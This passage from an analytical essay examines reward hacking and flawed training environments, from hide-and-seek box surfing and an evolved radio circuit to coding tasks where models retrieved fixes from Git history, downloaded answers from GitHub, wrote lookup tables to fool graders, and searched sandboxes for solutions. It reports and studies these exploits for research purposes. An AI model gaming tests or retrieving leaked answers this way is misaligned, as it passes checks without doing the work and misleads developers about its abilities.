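The implemented design explains box surfing well in hindsight, but it didn't help the people who built it see surfing coming. The rules that made surfing possible were there from the first game, and OpenAI's engineers had access to all of them, yet OpenAI admits that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies. In principle, someone could have worked out from the code that surfing would earn the seekers reward, but nobody did. Nobody could have learned from the code alone that the seekers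 would need hundreds of millions of games to find it.

### One behaviour, two repairs

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from badly constrained environments partly by whether the fix is to change the reward or the environment. In their collection, they class the shield exploit as a flawed reward and the StarCraft walk-out as a flawed environment. But they concede that the walk-out would have counted as a flawed reward if the StarCraft researchers had penalised agents for letting the built-in AI take over.

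To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Agents that stay and fight win 40 percent of their battles, while agents that leave and let the built-in AI fight for them win 80 percent. The average reward is 0.8 for leaving and 0.4 for fighting, so the best policy is to leave.

The researchers could change the transition rules, P, so that units that leave the field always lose. Leaving then earns 0, which is less than the 0.4 earned by fighting. Or they could keep the rules and change the reward, R, by subtracting a penalty c whenever the agents leave. Leaving then earns 0.8 − c, which is less than 0.4 if c is greater than 0.4. Changing either P or R alone can therefore make fighting the best policy.

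With a penalty of exactly 0.8, the two repairs give every policy the same average reward, including policies that leave some of the time. Leaving earns 0.2 after a win and −0.8 after a loss, which averages to 0. An observer therefore can't determine from the original exploit, or from the success of a repair, whether the flaw was in the reward or in the simulator.

Smaller penalties are less reliable. Beginners might win only 10 percent of their battles, and the table shows what they would learn to do.

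| Version of the task | Average reward for leaving | Best choice if fighting wins 40% | Best choice if fighting wins 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 0.8 | Leave | Leave |
| Units that leave always lose | 0 | Fight | Fight |
| Penalty of 0.3 | 0.5 | Leave | Leave |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.3 | Fight | Leave |

With a penalty of 0.5, skilled agents would do best to fight, but beginners would do better to leave, and so might never become skilled. The penalty could also stop working if the built-in AI improved. For example, if it won 95 percent of its battles, leaving would earn 0.45 and again beat fighting at 0.4. The changed boundary has neither problem. So the choice of repair affects what agents will learn in a new setting, even when both repairs give the same best policy in the old one.

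Researchers have classified the same exploit both as a flaw in the reward and as a flaw in the environment. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, list the endless running in hide-and-seek as reward hacking and attribute it to the lack of a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues list it under environmental weaknesses because OpenAI fixed it by changing both the reward and the arena. Pan and colleagues also found a simulator bug while studying faulty rewards. When they rewarded a plane in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving without shooting, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued.

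This is a problem for anyone who counts errors in the reward as part of the designed objective, on the grounds that training optimises the reward, but leaves out simulator bugs. Whether the StarCraft walk-out was part of the objective would then depend on which file the researchers chose to edit afterwards.

### Bug or clever strategy

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI were pleased when seekers climbed ramps, but they list box surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" that come from small inaccuracies in the environment. Both behaviors get seekers over a wall, and training rewarded both for the same reason.

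Surprise alone doesn't distinguish an exploit from a legitimate strategy. Surfing surprised the hide-and-seek team and the first four stages did not, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, but researchers often welcome surprises. In one StarCraft battle, six Zealots face 24 smaller enemies called Zerglings, and the benchmark's creators suggested holding a narrow passage. The agents in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead sent one or two units to draw most of the enemies away and die, while the others hid in a corner. The enemies then crossed the arena and waited there until the hidden group attacked them from behind. The paper presents this as an interesting alternative strategy, but one could also call it an exploit of a built-in AI that waits in place after losing sight of its opponents.

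Realism is a slightly better criterion. Dharna and colleagues explain that the hide-and-seek designers wanted strategies that a human player might try, and no human can slide a box across the floor while standing on it. But humans can't lock a box in place at will either, as OpenAI's agents do whenever they build a fort. Locking differs from surfing because the designers chose to make it possible. The answer therefore depends again on what the designers intended, as it would under the intentional designer stance.

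Their intentions seem to have been mixed. Bowen Baker, who designed and guided the project with two colleagues, told Quanta Magazine that nobody expected box surfing to happen but that "it was exciting when it did." The project's purpose was to see how far competition would drive agents to use tools. Surfing served that purpose, since it led to two of the six stages that the paper reports, whereas endless running could end the competition early. Surfing would be useless to someone who wanted to train real robots, because it depends on a force that no real robot could apply. Surfing therefore has no single status in M*, the environment as its makers meant it to be, because whether it is a bug or a discovery depends on the purpose.

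Researchers' approval of a behaviour is also a poor predictor of how it will carry over to new tasks. The researchers approved of fort building and tested whether it helped agents learn to build a shelter around a fixed cylinder. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned this slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, though they ended up equally good. The researchers had reset the final layer of each network before the test, so the test measured how easily agents could reuse a skill, not whether they still had it. Even so, anyone who expected the agents to have a head start because they were "designed to build forts" would have been wrong.

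### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method of treating a written reward as evidence of the intended one, turns the idea that flaws are not part of the objective into mathematics. In their model, each path ξ that the robot can take has a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many steps it spends on grass. A reward is a set of weights w on those features, so the path earns w · φ(ξ). The designer truly wants w\* but writes w̃. M̃ is the training environment without its reward. The probability that she writes w̃ is

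P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

where E averages over the paths that a robot optimising w̃ would take in M̃. In other words, a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in training that is good by her own true standard. The number β measures how careful she is. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one that works best. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

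P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

P(w\*) is how plausible each candidate was before the robot saw the written reward. The robot ends up with a range of rewards that the designer might have meant, and it chooses a path that does well under the worst of them. The paper acknowledges that this caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones.

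The paper also tests the method on a version of reward hacking. Two sensors identify the terrain, and during training they always agree. The test world adds lava, which one sensor reads as the target and the other as grass. A robot that optimises the written reward literally may head for the lava, while the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a racing game in which points and winning go together when the designer writes the reward but not in later environments. The CoastRunners boat, however, found its lagoon in the same game it trained on.

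That difference matters because the formula assumes that the written reward worked in training. The StarCraft walk-out shows what happens when it didn't. In this example, the invented win rates stay the same, and the designer can write one of two rewards, "win" or "win, with a heavy penalty for leaving". She writes "win". She might want wins by any means, or only wins that her agents fight for themselves. We assume that these are equally likely beforehand and that β is 20, which describes a careful designer.

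In the simulator as it actually ran, the reward "win" produces agents that leave. Leaving is worth 0.8 to a designer who wants wins by any means and 0 to one who wants her agents to fight. The reward with the penalty produces agents that fight, which is worth 0.4 to either designer. The formula gives the first designer a probability of e¹⁶/(e¹⁶ + e⁸), or about 0.9997, of writing "win", and the second a probability of 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.0003. A robot given "win" therefore infers, with odds of about 3,000 to 1, that the designer is happy for it to leave.

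The result changes if M̃ is the simulator as the designer imagined it, in which units that leave lose. Both rewards then produce agents that fight, so her choice of "win" doesn't help tell the two possible designers apart, and the odds stay even. In the real simulator, leaving is worth 0.8 to one possible designer and 0 to the other, while fighting is worth 0.4 to both. Both options average 0.4, but a robot that plans for the worst case will fight.

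Inverse reward design can therefore keep an exploited flaw out of the objective, but only if someone specifies the designer's mistaken beliefs about the simulator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by defining M̃ as the world in which the designer believes the robot will operate. But hardly anyone writes such beliefs down, and a designer who could describe exactly how hers differed from the simulator would probably fix the simulator instead.

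The method works better for flaws that first appear after training, and later papers describe it in those terms. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents it as a remedy for rewards that work in training but might not suit new environments, such as a self-driving car's reward that engineers wrote for clear weather. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also describes the method as avoiding problems that arise in test environments. The original paper describes its model of human error as simple and leaves systematic mistakes for future work. An unnoticed simulator bug is a systematic mistake, since it can affect every reward designed for that simulator.

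The assumption is more reasonable when designers have seen how the trained agents behave and kept the reward. Foerster's team changed the boundary after watching its units leave the battlefield, but OpenAI left both the reward and the physics alone after watching its seekers surf. By the logic of inverse reward design, OpenAI's choice is evidence that the designers didn't much mind surfing, which fits Baker's excitement better than it fits the paper's list of unwanted behaviours.

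## A learned copy of Doom and an evolved circuit: flaws that nobody wrote

The rule that let hide-and-seek agents surf on boxes was in the simulator's code, where a patient engineer could have found it. Other flaws were not written by anyone, such as the mistakes a neural network makes when it imitates a game, or the signals a physical circuit can pick up from unrelated machines nearby. Both have led to well-known exploits and make it harder to say what "the environment as it runs" includes.

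### Training inside an imitation

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller to play one scenario from Doom, a 1993 shooting game. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player can step left, step right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

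The controller never practised in Doom itself. The procedure had six steps:

1. A program played 10,000 games with random moves and recorded the moves and the images.
2. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers, the player's move and its own memory of the game so far.
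4. The second network then replaced the game. It took in a move and generated the next moment, without any Doom software running.
5. An evolutionary algorithm tried out many controllers in this imitation and bred new ones from those that survived longest.
6. Ha and Schmidhuber put the resulting controller into the real game.

The controller was tiny, with 1,088 adjustable weights, one for each number it received. Of those numbers, 64 described the image and the other 1,024 came from the prediction network's memory.

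In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing throughout some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish, which no rule in Doom allows. The prediction network had learned only from random play, so its predictions could go wrong in situations that random play seldom reaches. The controller could also read the network's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

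Nobody intended this flaw, and training rewarded the controller for using it. The case is unusual because the intended environment, M*, exists as a program, so anyone can run the same controller in the learned copy and in Doom and compare the scores.

### Scores in the imitation and in the game

The prediction network generates several possible next moments, each with a probability, and the program draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At 1 the program uses the network's own probabilities. Lower values make the most likely outcome even more likely, and higher values make unlikely outcomes less rare. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The figures after the ± signs show how much scores varied between games.

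| Temperature in training | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, random moves in the real game scored 210 ± 108, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820 ± 58.

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller came within 14 steps of the maximum score in the imitation, as we would expect from the implemented design. We would expect skill in Doom from the intended design, but the same controller did no better than random moves in the real game. The gap between the two scores was 1,893 steps. At 1.00 the gap was only 277, and at 1.15 the controller did better in the real game than in the imitation. Someone who predicted from the intended design that this last controller would be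 good at Doom would have been right.

At 0.10, though, the monsters fail to fire whatever the controller does, so the near-perfect score did not require an exploit. Nearly every controller survives, so the evolutionary algorithm has almost no differences in score to select on. It didn't select for dodging or anything else that matters in Doom, which is why the evolved controller plays like a random one. With the vanishing fireballs, by contrast, the controller had to move in a particular way to earn its score.

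*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) separates the two situations by applying Skalse and colleagues' test for hackable rewards to the transition rules P. An imitation is *exploitable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the average score in the imitation while lowering it in the real environment. An imitation that gives every policy the same score can't reverse any ranking, so it is useless but not exploitable. An imitation is exploitable if it ranks a controller that extinguishes fireballs above one that dodges them, and the dodger does better in Doom.

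The paper proves that exploitable errors are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also proves that any such error in P can be redescribed as a hackable error in R. This gives some formal support to people who call simulator exploits reward hacking, although it doesn't establish whether to repair P or R. The reverse redescription isn't always possible. For example, if the reward depends only on which button a player presses, and every player chooses buttons without regard to what happens in the game, no change to the rules of the world affects anyone's score, so an error in R can't be redescribed as an error in P.

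### Why randomness narrowed the gap

Suppose, as an invented example, that the prediction network gives a monster a 1 percent chance of firing at each step. A common way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5 the chance of firing falls to about one in 9,800, so about one in five full games of 2,100 steps would contain a fireball. At τ = 0.1 a monster would effectively never fire. At τ = 1.15 the chance of firing at each step rises to 1.8 percent. This pattern matches the table, where controllers trained at 0.10 and 0.50 learned nothing useful.

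Randomness also makes exploits less reliable. A trick that depends on steering the network's memory into a particular state will often fail if the next state is partly random. Dodging fireballs still works when they behave a little differently from game to game, and it also works in Doom. But the controller learns less when too much randomness makes the imitation too hard, which would explain the lower scores at 1.30.

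At temperature 1.15, the imitation's fireballs can move less predictably than real ones, and players sometimes die for no apparent reason, so it is not a more faithful copy of Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. The number of differences between M\* and M therefore doesn't measure the distance between the intended and implemented designs in the sense that matters for prediction, because an inaccuracy that makes survival harder can do less damage than one that gives free points.

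### An oscillator that was a radio

In the second case, the environment was a laboratory at the University of Sussex. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. Layzell wanted it to run at 25 kilohertz (25,000 cycles per second) without capacitors, the components that normally provide the timing. A computer controlled a board of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors in a huge number of ways. It set the switches, measured the output, scored the circuit and bred new circuits from the high scorers. This is evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning, but the score plays the same role as a reward.

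The scoring rule was:

score = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output and f is its average frequency, over 20 measurements in 2 milliseconds. The fraction f_min / f_max is the lowest measured frequency divided by the highest, and it rewards steadiness. The last bracket rewards closeness to 25 kilohertz. The constant k makes the frequency term equal 3 for a perfect signal. If f was 60 hertz or less, the circuit scored only a.

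The rule rewarded a strong output even if it was noise. Layzell chose this deliberately, because transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance and earlier runs that rewarded only oscillation had given evolution nothing to select.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. They used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial, along with an open switch that nobody had intended as a component.

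To see how the scoring rule allowed this, suppose strength is measured in volts. A real oscillator at exactly 25 kilohertz with an output of 0.1 volts scores 0.1 + 3 = 3.1. A circuit that generates no signal of its own but amplifies a stray one to 0.05 volts scores 0.05 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.75 if the signal averages 25 kilohertz and its lowest reading is 90 percent of its highest. The frequency meter ignored signals below 0.01 volts, so the circuit had to amplify a stray signal for it to count. The signal had to stay steady for only 2 milliseconds.

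The experimenters had foreseen a similar problem. They set the 60-hertz threshold to exclude the hum of British mains electricity, which is at 50 hertz. But their intended design did not rule out the kind of interference that the circuits later used.

### Moving the circuit to another room

Bird and Layzell do not report moving the radio circuit to another room. Without computers nearby, it would presumably have nothing to amplify and would lose most of its score, and if the computers were different, it would pick up whatever they emitted. An oscillator that worked as intended would instead keep oscillating wherever it had power.

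Other evolved circuits did fail when their surroundings changed. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when the oscilloscope used to observe them was unplugged, because current was flowing through the instrument to ground. Jason Lohn, who led a NASA group on evolved hardware, described a similar effect in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). Researchers sometimes powered an experiment through a faulty wire by mistake, and when they repaired the wire, many of the most promising circuits stopped working. The repair was almost a direct test of the intended design against the implemented one. Under the intended design, a good wire should do no harm, but the implemented design included the faulty wire.

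But a circuit can fail such a test even if it does what it was meant to do. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. The circuit did oscillate, but it depended on the quirks of its ten original transistors, and training had never penalized that dependence. Poor transfer is therefore evidence that a system relied on something specific to its training environment, but not that it exploited a flaw in the scoring.

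### Where the environment ends

The Doom imitation consists entirely of the prediction network's roughly 1.7 million weights, the temperature, and a little surrounding code, such as a rule that the player dies when the predicted chance of death exceeds 50 percent. Its files contain all of its flaws, though nobody could list them by reading the weights.

The laboratory has no such boundary. Dharna and colleagues conclude from the radio that once an optimiser is exposed to the real world, anything that can influence its objective can become part of the "effective environment". But if the implemented design includes everything present in training, no behaviour could count against the account, because something in the room must have made the circuit's behaviour possible.

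The account becomes testable if it includes only the features that affected which behaviours scored well, as the selected-function view suggests. The brick patterns on Doom's walls were present in training, and the compression network even reproduced them in detail, but they presumably made no difference to survival. The computers in the Sussex laboratory affected the radio's score. The restricted account therefore predicts that switching off the computers would ruin the radio and that repainting the laboratory would not, and either prediction could be wrong.

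Finding out which features matter can take careful experiments. Some of the Sussex oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, but they didn't need the iron. Disconnecting it had only disturbed them, and after a restart they worked whether it was on or off. They did depend on the order in which the computer set their switches, and failed if that order differed from the original one.

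Such experiments require a finished circuit. Before the search began, nobody could have listed every physical influence that a circuit might use, and Bird and Layzell argue that this openness allowed evolution to build a new kind of sensor. As with box surfing, the exploit is easier to explain from the implemented design than to predict from it.

Designers can also reduce the problem by deciding in advance what a system may rely on. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) divides a robot simulator's features into those with a real counterpart and arbitrary "implementation aspects" that fill the gaps. For example, if a real sensor returns some value between 0 and 13, a simulator might always return 7, and a controller could come to depend on that. Jakobi proposes varying the arbitrary features at random from one trial to the next, so that only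 controllers that ignore them score well every time. For the radio, this would have meant testing each circuit in several rooms or with the computers switched on and off.

The variation has to be between trials. In earlier work, Jakobi and colleagues added a constant level of extra noise to a simulator, and the controllers that evolved used the noise and failed on the real robot. Ha and Schmidhuber's fixed temperature carries the same risk in principle, but it did little harm there, since their agent scored 1,092 in the real game. Jakobi considers identifying the arbitrary features the hardest part of the method, and with too much variation no good controller evolves.

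Roboticists now use exploits to find flaws in learned imitations of the real world. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues trained robot controllers entirely inside neural networks that imitate real-world camera footage. They searched for controllers that earned artificially high scores, ran them on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the networks on the recordings. For a humanoid robot learning to lift a box, they repeated this seven times, which produced 4.4 of the 20.9 hours of training data.

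## Coding environments: weak tests and leaked answers

Much of the recent evidence on flaws and repairs comes from environments that train models to write software. Builders assemble thousands of these environments from code that other people wrote for other purposes, and in 2026 several groups published counts of the mistakes they found. Each earlier case involved one small team, but many people contribute to coding environments, so it is less obvious whose intentions define the intended design. The builders also patched many flaws and observed how their models behaved afterward.

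### From a public repository to a training task

A coding task usually starts from a bug that somebody has already fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the standard method. Builders search a public code repository for an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature) and the change that resolved it. They give the model the issue and a snapshot of the project from just before the fix, but hide the tests that fail on the snapshot and pass after the fix. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code. The grader then runs the hidden tests and typically gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

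The makers want a model that can work out a correct fix from the issue and the code, but the environment rewards any code that passes the tests.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Hidden tests can be as weak as the three lists in the sorting example. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, first released in June 2026 and revised in November, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs. An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the issue, the tests, the first 30 lines of the real fix, and instructions to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. When a patch passed, another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the real fix.

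On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 percent), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the real fix. The June version had reported 28.6 percent, but on three tasks the supposed exploits turned out to be the real fix. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose to 57.8 percent, but it was 32 percent when that attacker saw none of the real fix. So the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It may also overstate the problem, since a patch can differ from the real fix and still be acceptable, and nobody tells a model in training to write wrong patches.

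The audit also checked attempts that tests had selected for training. For SWE-smith, a public collection, researchers trained a coding model on 5,016 attempts, keeping each one because its patch passed the tests. The audit ran 873 of these patches, all of which differed in text from the real fix. Of the 873, 19.4 percent gave a different answer from the real fix on a case that the issue describes, and a reviewing model judged 6.9 percent to be wrong fixes. One patch judged wrong checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table, much like the memorising program in the sorting example. The audit establishes that the tests selected wrong code, but not what a model learned from it, because it did not train models with and without the wrong patches.

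### Answers within reach

The developers have already published the answer to each task, so builders can easily leave a copy of it in the environment. Most projects track changes with Git, which stores every saved version of the code in a repository. Builders usually copy the whole repository and reset the project to an old version, but as Gui explains, resetting only moves a pointer. Later versions, including the fix, stay in the repository until someone removes them, and a model can read them with ordinary commands.

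*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often its models used such copies. In the CodeWorld environment, where the task is to add features to existing software, models recovered the finished code from leftover build folders, archives and caches. In one early run, they did this in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld attempts and 42.84 percent of rewarded attempts, so copying was a large part of what training reinforced. Zhang and colleagues deleted the copies, removed the Git history that exposed fixes, and protected the test files from tampering. They do not report how often models found other exploits afterwards.

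A copied fix is usually correct code, unlike a patch that fools a weak test. The environment's makers object only to how the model got it, and many of them would not object outside training, where a programmer who finds that a newer release has fixed a bug ought to use the fix. Looking it up is an exploit in training because the makers want the model to learn to repair code rather than retrieve solutions. Some of them say so in the task itself. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on language models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes explicit instructions against retrieving existing solutions, so at least this part of the intended design is written down.

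Feedback can leak information too. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found that SWE-rebench V2, another public collection, listed every hidden test by name, with its result, after every failed submission. If a failed test were named "test_empty_list", for example, the model would know which case to handle next.

Other tasks have the opposite fault and reject honest work. Zarov and colleagues found tasks in the R2E-Gym collection that had no problem statement. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative essay on why language models cheat, points out that even careful makers produce such tasks. Experts reviewed the hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, which is not meant for training, yet about a third of its official solutions contained an error. Of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, 18.8 percent tested for functions that the problem description never specified.

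A test that no honest answer can pass does little harm in an environment without exploits, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a group of attempts that all score 0 gives the training algorithm nothing to reinforce. But if the environment also has a leak, exploiting it is the only behaviour that training can reinforce.

### The 305 fixes

Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning trained teams of up to nine copies of one model on 147 environments, many of them for coding. They knew of evidence that exploits learned in coding environments can lead to wider misbehaviour, and they checked the environments throughout the run. Every one to three days, they scanned 10,000 to 100,000 attempts for warning signs, such as downloads from code-hosting sites or many attempts with exactly the same score. For the three best attempts in each environment, they rebuilt the finished work to see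 what it did.

They merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The table lists the kinds of fixes and how many repositories needed at least one of each. Many repositories needed several.

| Kind of problem | Typical example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked references | Feedback or error messages contain the answer or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Recoverable solutions | The answer is in Git history, mounted files or an online source | 14 |
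| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch calls an existing one | 15 |
| Lookup tables | A program contains stored outputs for the public test cases | 2 |
| Constant answers | Always answering "error" earns much of the score | 16 |
| Reward design | Reward grows with the number of tool calls, or passive play scores as well as active play | 11 |
| Crashes | Memory limits or stalled servers end an attempt | 49 |
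| Failures of a model used as grader | The grader gives no verdict or runs out of time | 11 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | The reference answer is wrong, or nobody could pass | 34 |
| Faulty task lists | Prompts are empty, or tasks come in order of difficulty | 3 |
| Premature endings | An input that the grader never scored ends the attempt | 24 |
| Repeat submissions | The grader scores the same attempt again | 48 |
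| Collisions between agents | Several agents overwrite the same files | 24 |
| False alarms and hidden results | A safeguard blocks honest work, or the agent can't see its results | 23 |

In one case, a database server that was supposed to be written in Rust delegated its work to a Python server that it started. In another environment, a program that printed "error" for every input scored 75 percent as high as the best honest program, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score.

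As with box surfing, many of these problems were first noticed in the model's attempts rather than in code review, according to Zarov and colleagues. They count environments, but don't report what share of all reward came from exploits or compare the run with one that had no repairs.

Repairs during a run also mean that "the environment as it runs" is a series of versions, and the model trained on all of them. A leak that stayed open for two days could have shaped the model even if the final version has no leak, so someone who predicted the model's behaviour from the final code could miss its effect.

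### Whose intentions count

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* sampled another public training set and found two tasks in which the developers had bundled unrelated work with the bug fix. The tests checked only the unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

The developers wrote the tests to check their own changes, so they had no reason to object. Whoever packaged the tasks wanted tests for the bug. A laboratory that trains on the set wants a model that repairs bugs, and its staff may never open these two tasks because training sets can be very large. General Reasoning's environments, for example, contain about 2.2 million tasks. Nobody introduced the flaw on purpose. It appeared when one group used another's work as a reward, as OpenAI did when it trained a model on the CoastRunners game score.

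Anyone applying the intentional designer stance, which derives a thing's function from its designer's goals, has to pick one of these groups as the designer. The laboratory has the best claim, because it can repair the environments or discard a bad run, while the developers' intentions affect the model only through the tests they wrote. But a laboratory's intentions are mostly general and may not settle whether a particular shortcut is acceptable.

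Contractors, employees and data businesses each decide when a model should be rewarded for asking a question or admitting that it is stuck, and *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* suggests that their decisions may follow no common rule. Its author has no direct evidence for this. If it is true, the training as a whole has no single intended design, although each environment still rewards a definite set of behaviours.

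People in the industry seem to agree that environments should resist exploits. The research group Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories, who consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key sign of quality. A general wish like this can cover flaws that nobody has thought of, so it gives a reason to treat leaked answers as outside the intended design even if the person who packaged the task never considered them.

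### Repair and toleration as evidence

When makers fix a flaw soon after finding it, they probably never wanted it. General Reasoning's fixes are therefore good evidence of what it wanted, but weaker evidence of what the builders of the public collections wanted. However, some of the 305 fixes changed deliberate features, loosening safeguards that General Reasoning had added but that turned out to block legitimate programs.

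Leaving a known flaw in place suggests that the makers accept it, but only if they could easily have removed it. Suppose makers who object to a flaw leave it in 10 percent of the time when it is easy to fix and 80 percent of the time when it is hard to fix, while makers who don't mind it leave it in 95 percent of the time either way. An observer who thought both attitudes equally likely, and then learned the flaw was still there, should put the odds that the makers don't mind it at 95 to 10 if the fix was easy. If the fix was hard, the odds are only 95 to 80, so the flaw's presence is very weak evidence that they don't mind it.

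Repairing coding tasks often takes a lot of engineering time. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. The audit found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. The maintainers presumably didn't know about these remaining flaws, so we can't infer from them what the maintainers accept.

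Language models can write new tests more cheaply, but 61.9 percent of the model-written tests that the audit could check failed when run on the real fix. Adding such a test to a task that accepts wrong code would make the task reject correct code. An environment's maker may therefore have good reason to leave a flaw in place even if they dislike it.

Zarov and colleagues describe a flaw of this sort in an environment where the model bets on past cricket matches. Its bets won 61.8 percent of the time, compared with the 57.5 percent that market odds implied, which suggests that it remembered some results from its earlier training on text. They say that memorised outcomes are harder to remove than other leaks, and they report no repair for this one. The lack of a reported repair is a poor reason to conclude that they wanted the model to bet from memory.

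A better test of whether makers accept a flaw is what they do when it becomes easier to fix. General Reasoning could not cut off the internet in every environment, because some tasks need downloads. It then built a filter that can block individual sites, and used it to block the sources of the answers. This suggests that it had left the connection open because it was hard to close, rather than because it accepted the exploits.

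In some cases, a repair can't reveal what the makers intended because they had no specific intention. One scientific grader in the audit accepts a map even when every value is scaled up by 34 percent. The auditors didn't repair it because an expert would first have to decide how much error to allow in the method.

### After the patch

After a flaw is patched, we would expect honest work if we went by the intended design. But if we went by the design as implemented, we would expect the model to do whatever now earns the most reward among the things it is likely to try, which may be another exploit.

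Zarov and colleagues saw this happen in OpenSWE, a collection whose Git history had contained the fixes. After they removed the history, 24 of 66 attempts in one audit downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. These attempts scored 0.58 on average and the rest scored 0.05, so the attempts that used downloads received about 87 percent of the total reward. The two groups may have faced different tasks, but the gap shows why a single patch achieved so little, since honest work scored so low that nearly any remaining exploit would score higher.

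In another environment, the model had to write a C compiler, which was tested on programs the model could see. To catch stored answers, the grader also used copies of those programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent wrote a lookup table that ignored names and spacing. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6 percent of the time. Zarov and colleagues advise fixing the general weakness rather than the particular trick, and they consider testing on freshly generated programs the complete solution.

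Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied repeated patching under controlled conditions, using simulated regulations instead of code. A model proposed strategies for scoring well under a set of rules, and whenever it found a loophole, the researchers' program added a rule to close it. The model kept finding loopholes, and the later ones were subtler. But the reward gave extra credit for beating the best score so far and no credit for strategies that broke a newly added rule, so it pushed the model towards new loopholes more strongly than an ordinary coding task would.

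Repeated repairs sometimes succeed. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on office tasks with a lenient grader, which once gave full marks to an attempt with 90 rejected commands in 144 turns. Training collapsed as malformed commands spread. The researchers deducted points for each malformed command, and later shortened the attempts, but training collapsed again after each change. Finally, they ended each attempt at its first malformed command and gave it no reward, and training stayed stable for the remaining 100 steps. With each repair, they also went back to an earlier copy of the model, which undid some of its learning.

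According to *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's engineers used a "hack agent" to search the coding environments for leaks before training began. Each round of cleaning exposed further weaknesses, and they continued until the agent found none. During training, a grader gave zero reward to any attempt it confirmed had relied on a leaked answer. Such attempts stayed below 2 percent, but that figure excludes exploits the grader missed. Zarov and colleagues found the finished code in 519 of the 2,698 tasks in a MiMo coding environment they used, though it is unclear whether Xiaomi had cleaned those tasks in the same way.

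To test what models do when no exploit can work, Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, three times each, in a sandbox without a network connection or any later version of the code. The models could read files but not change them. Nearly every model still searched for the fix. They looked through Git's internal storage for deleted versions, tried to reach GitHub and scanned the disk for newer copies of the code. One model reasoned that in benchmarks "often they clone the repo at base commit", so the fix might still be there. The models made no such searches on two of the easier tasks, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice.

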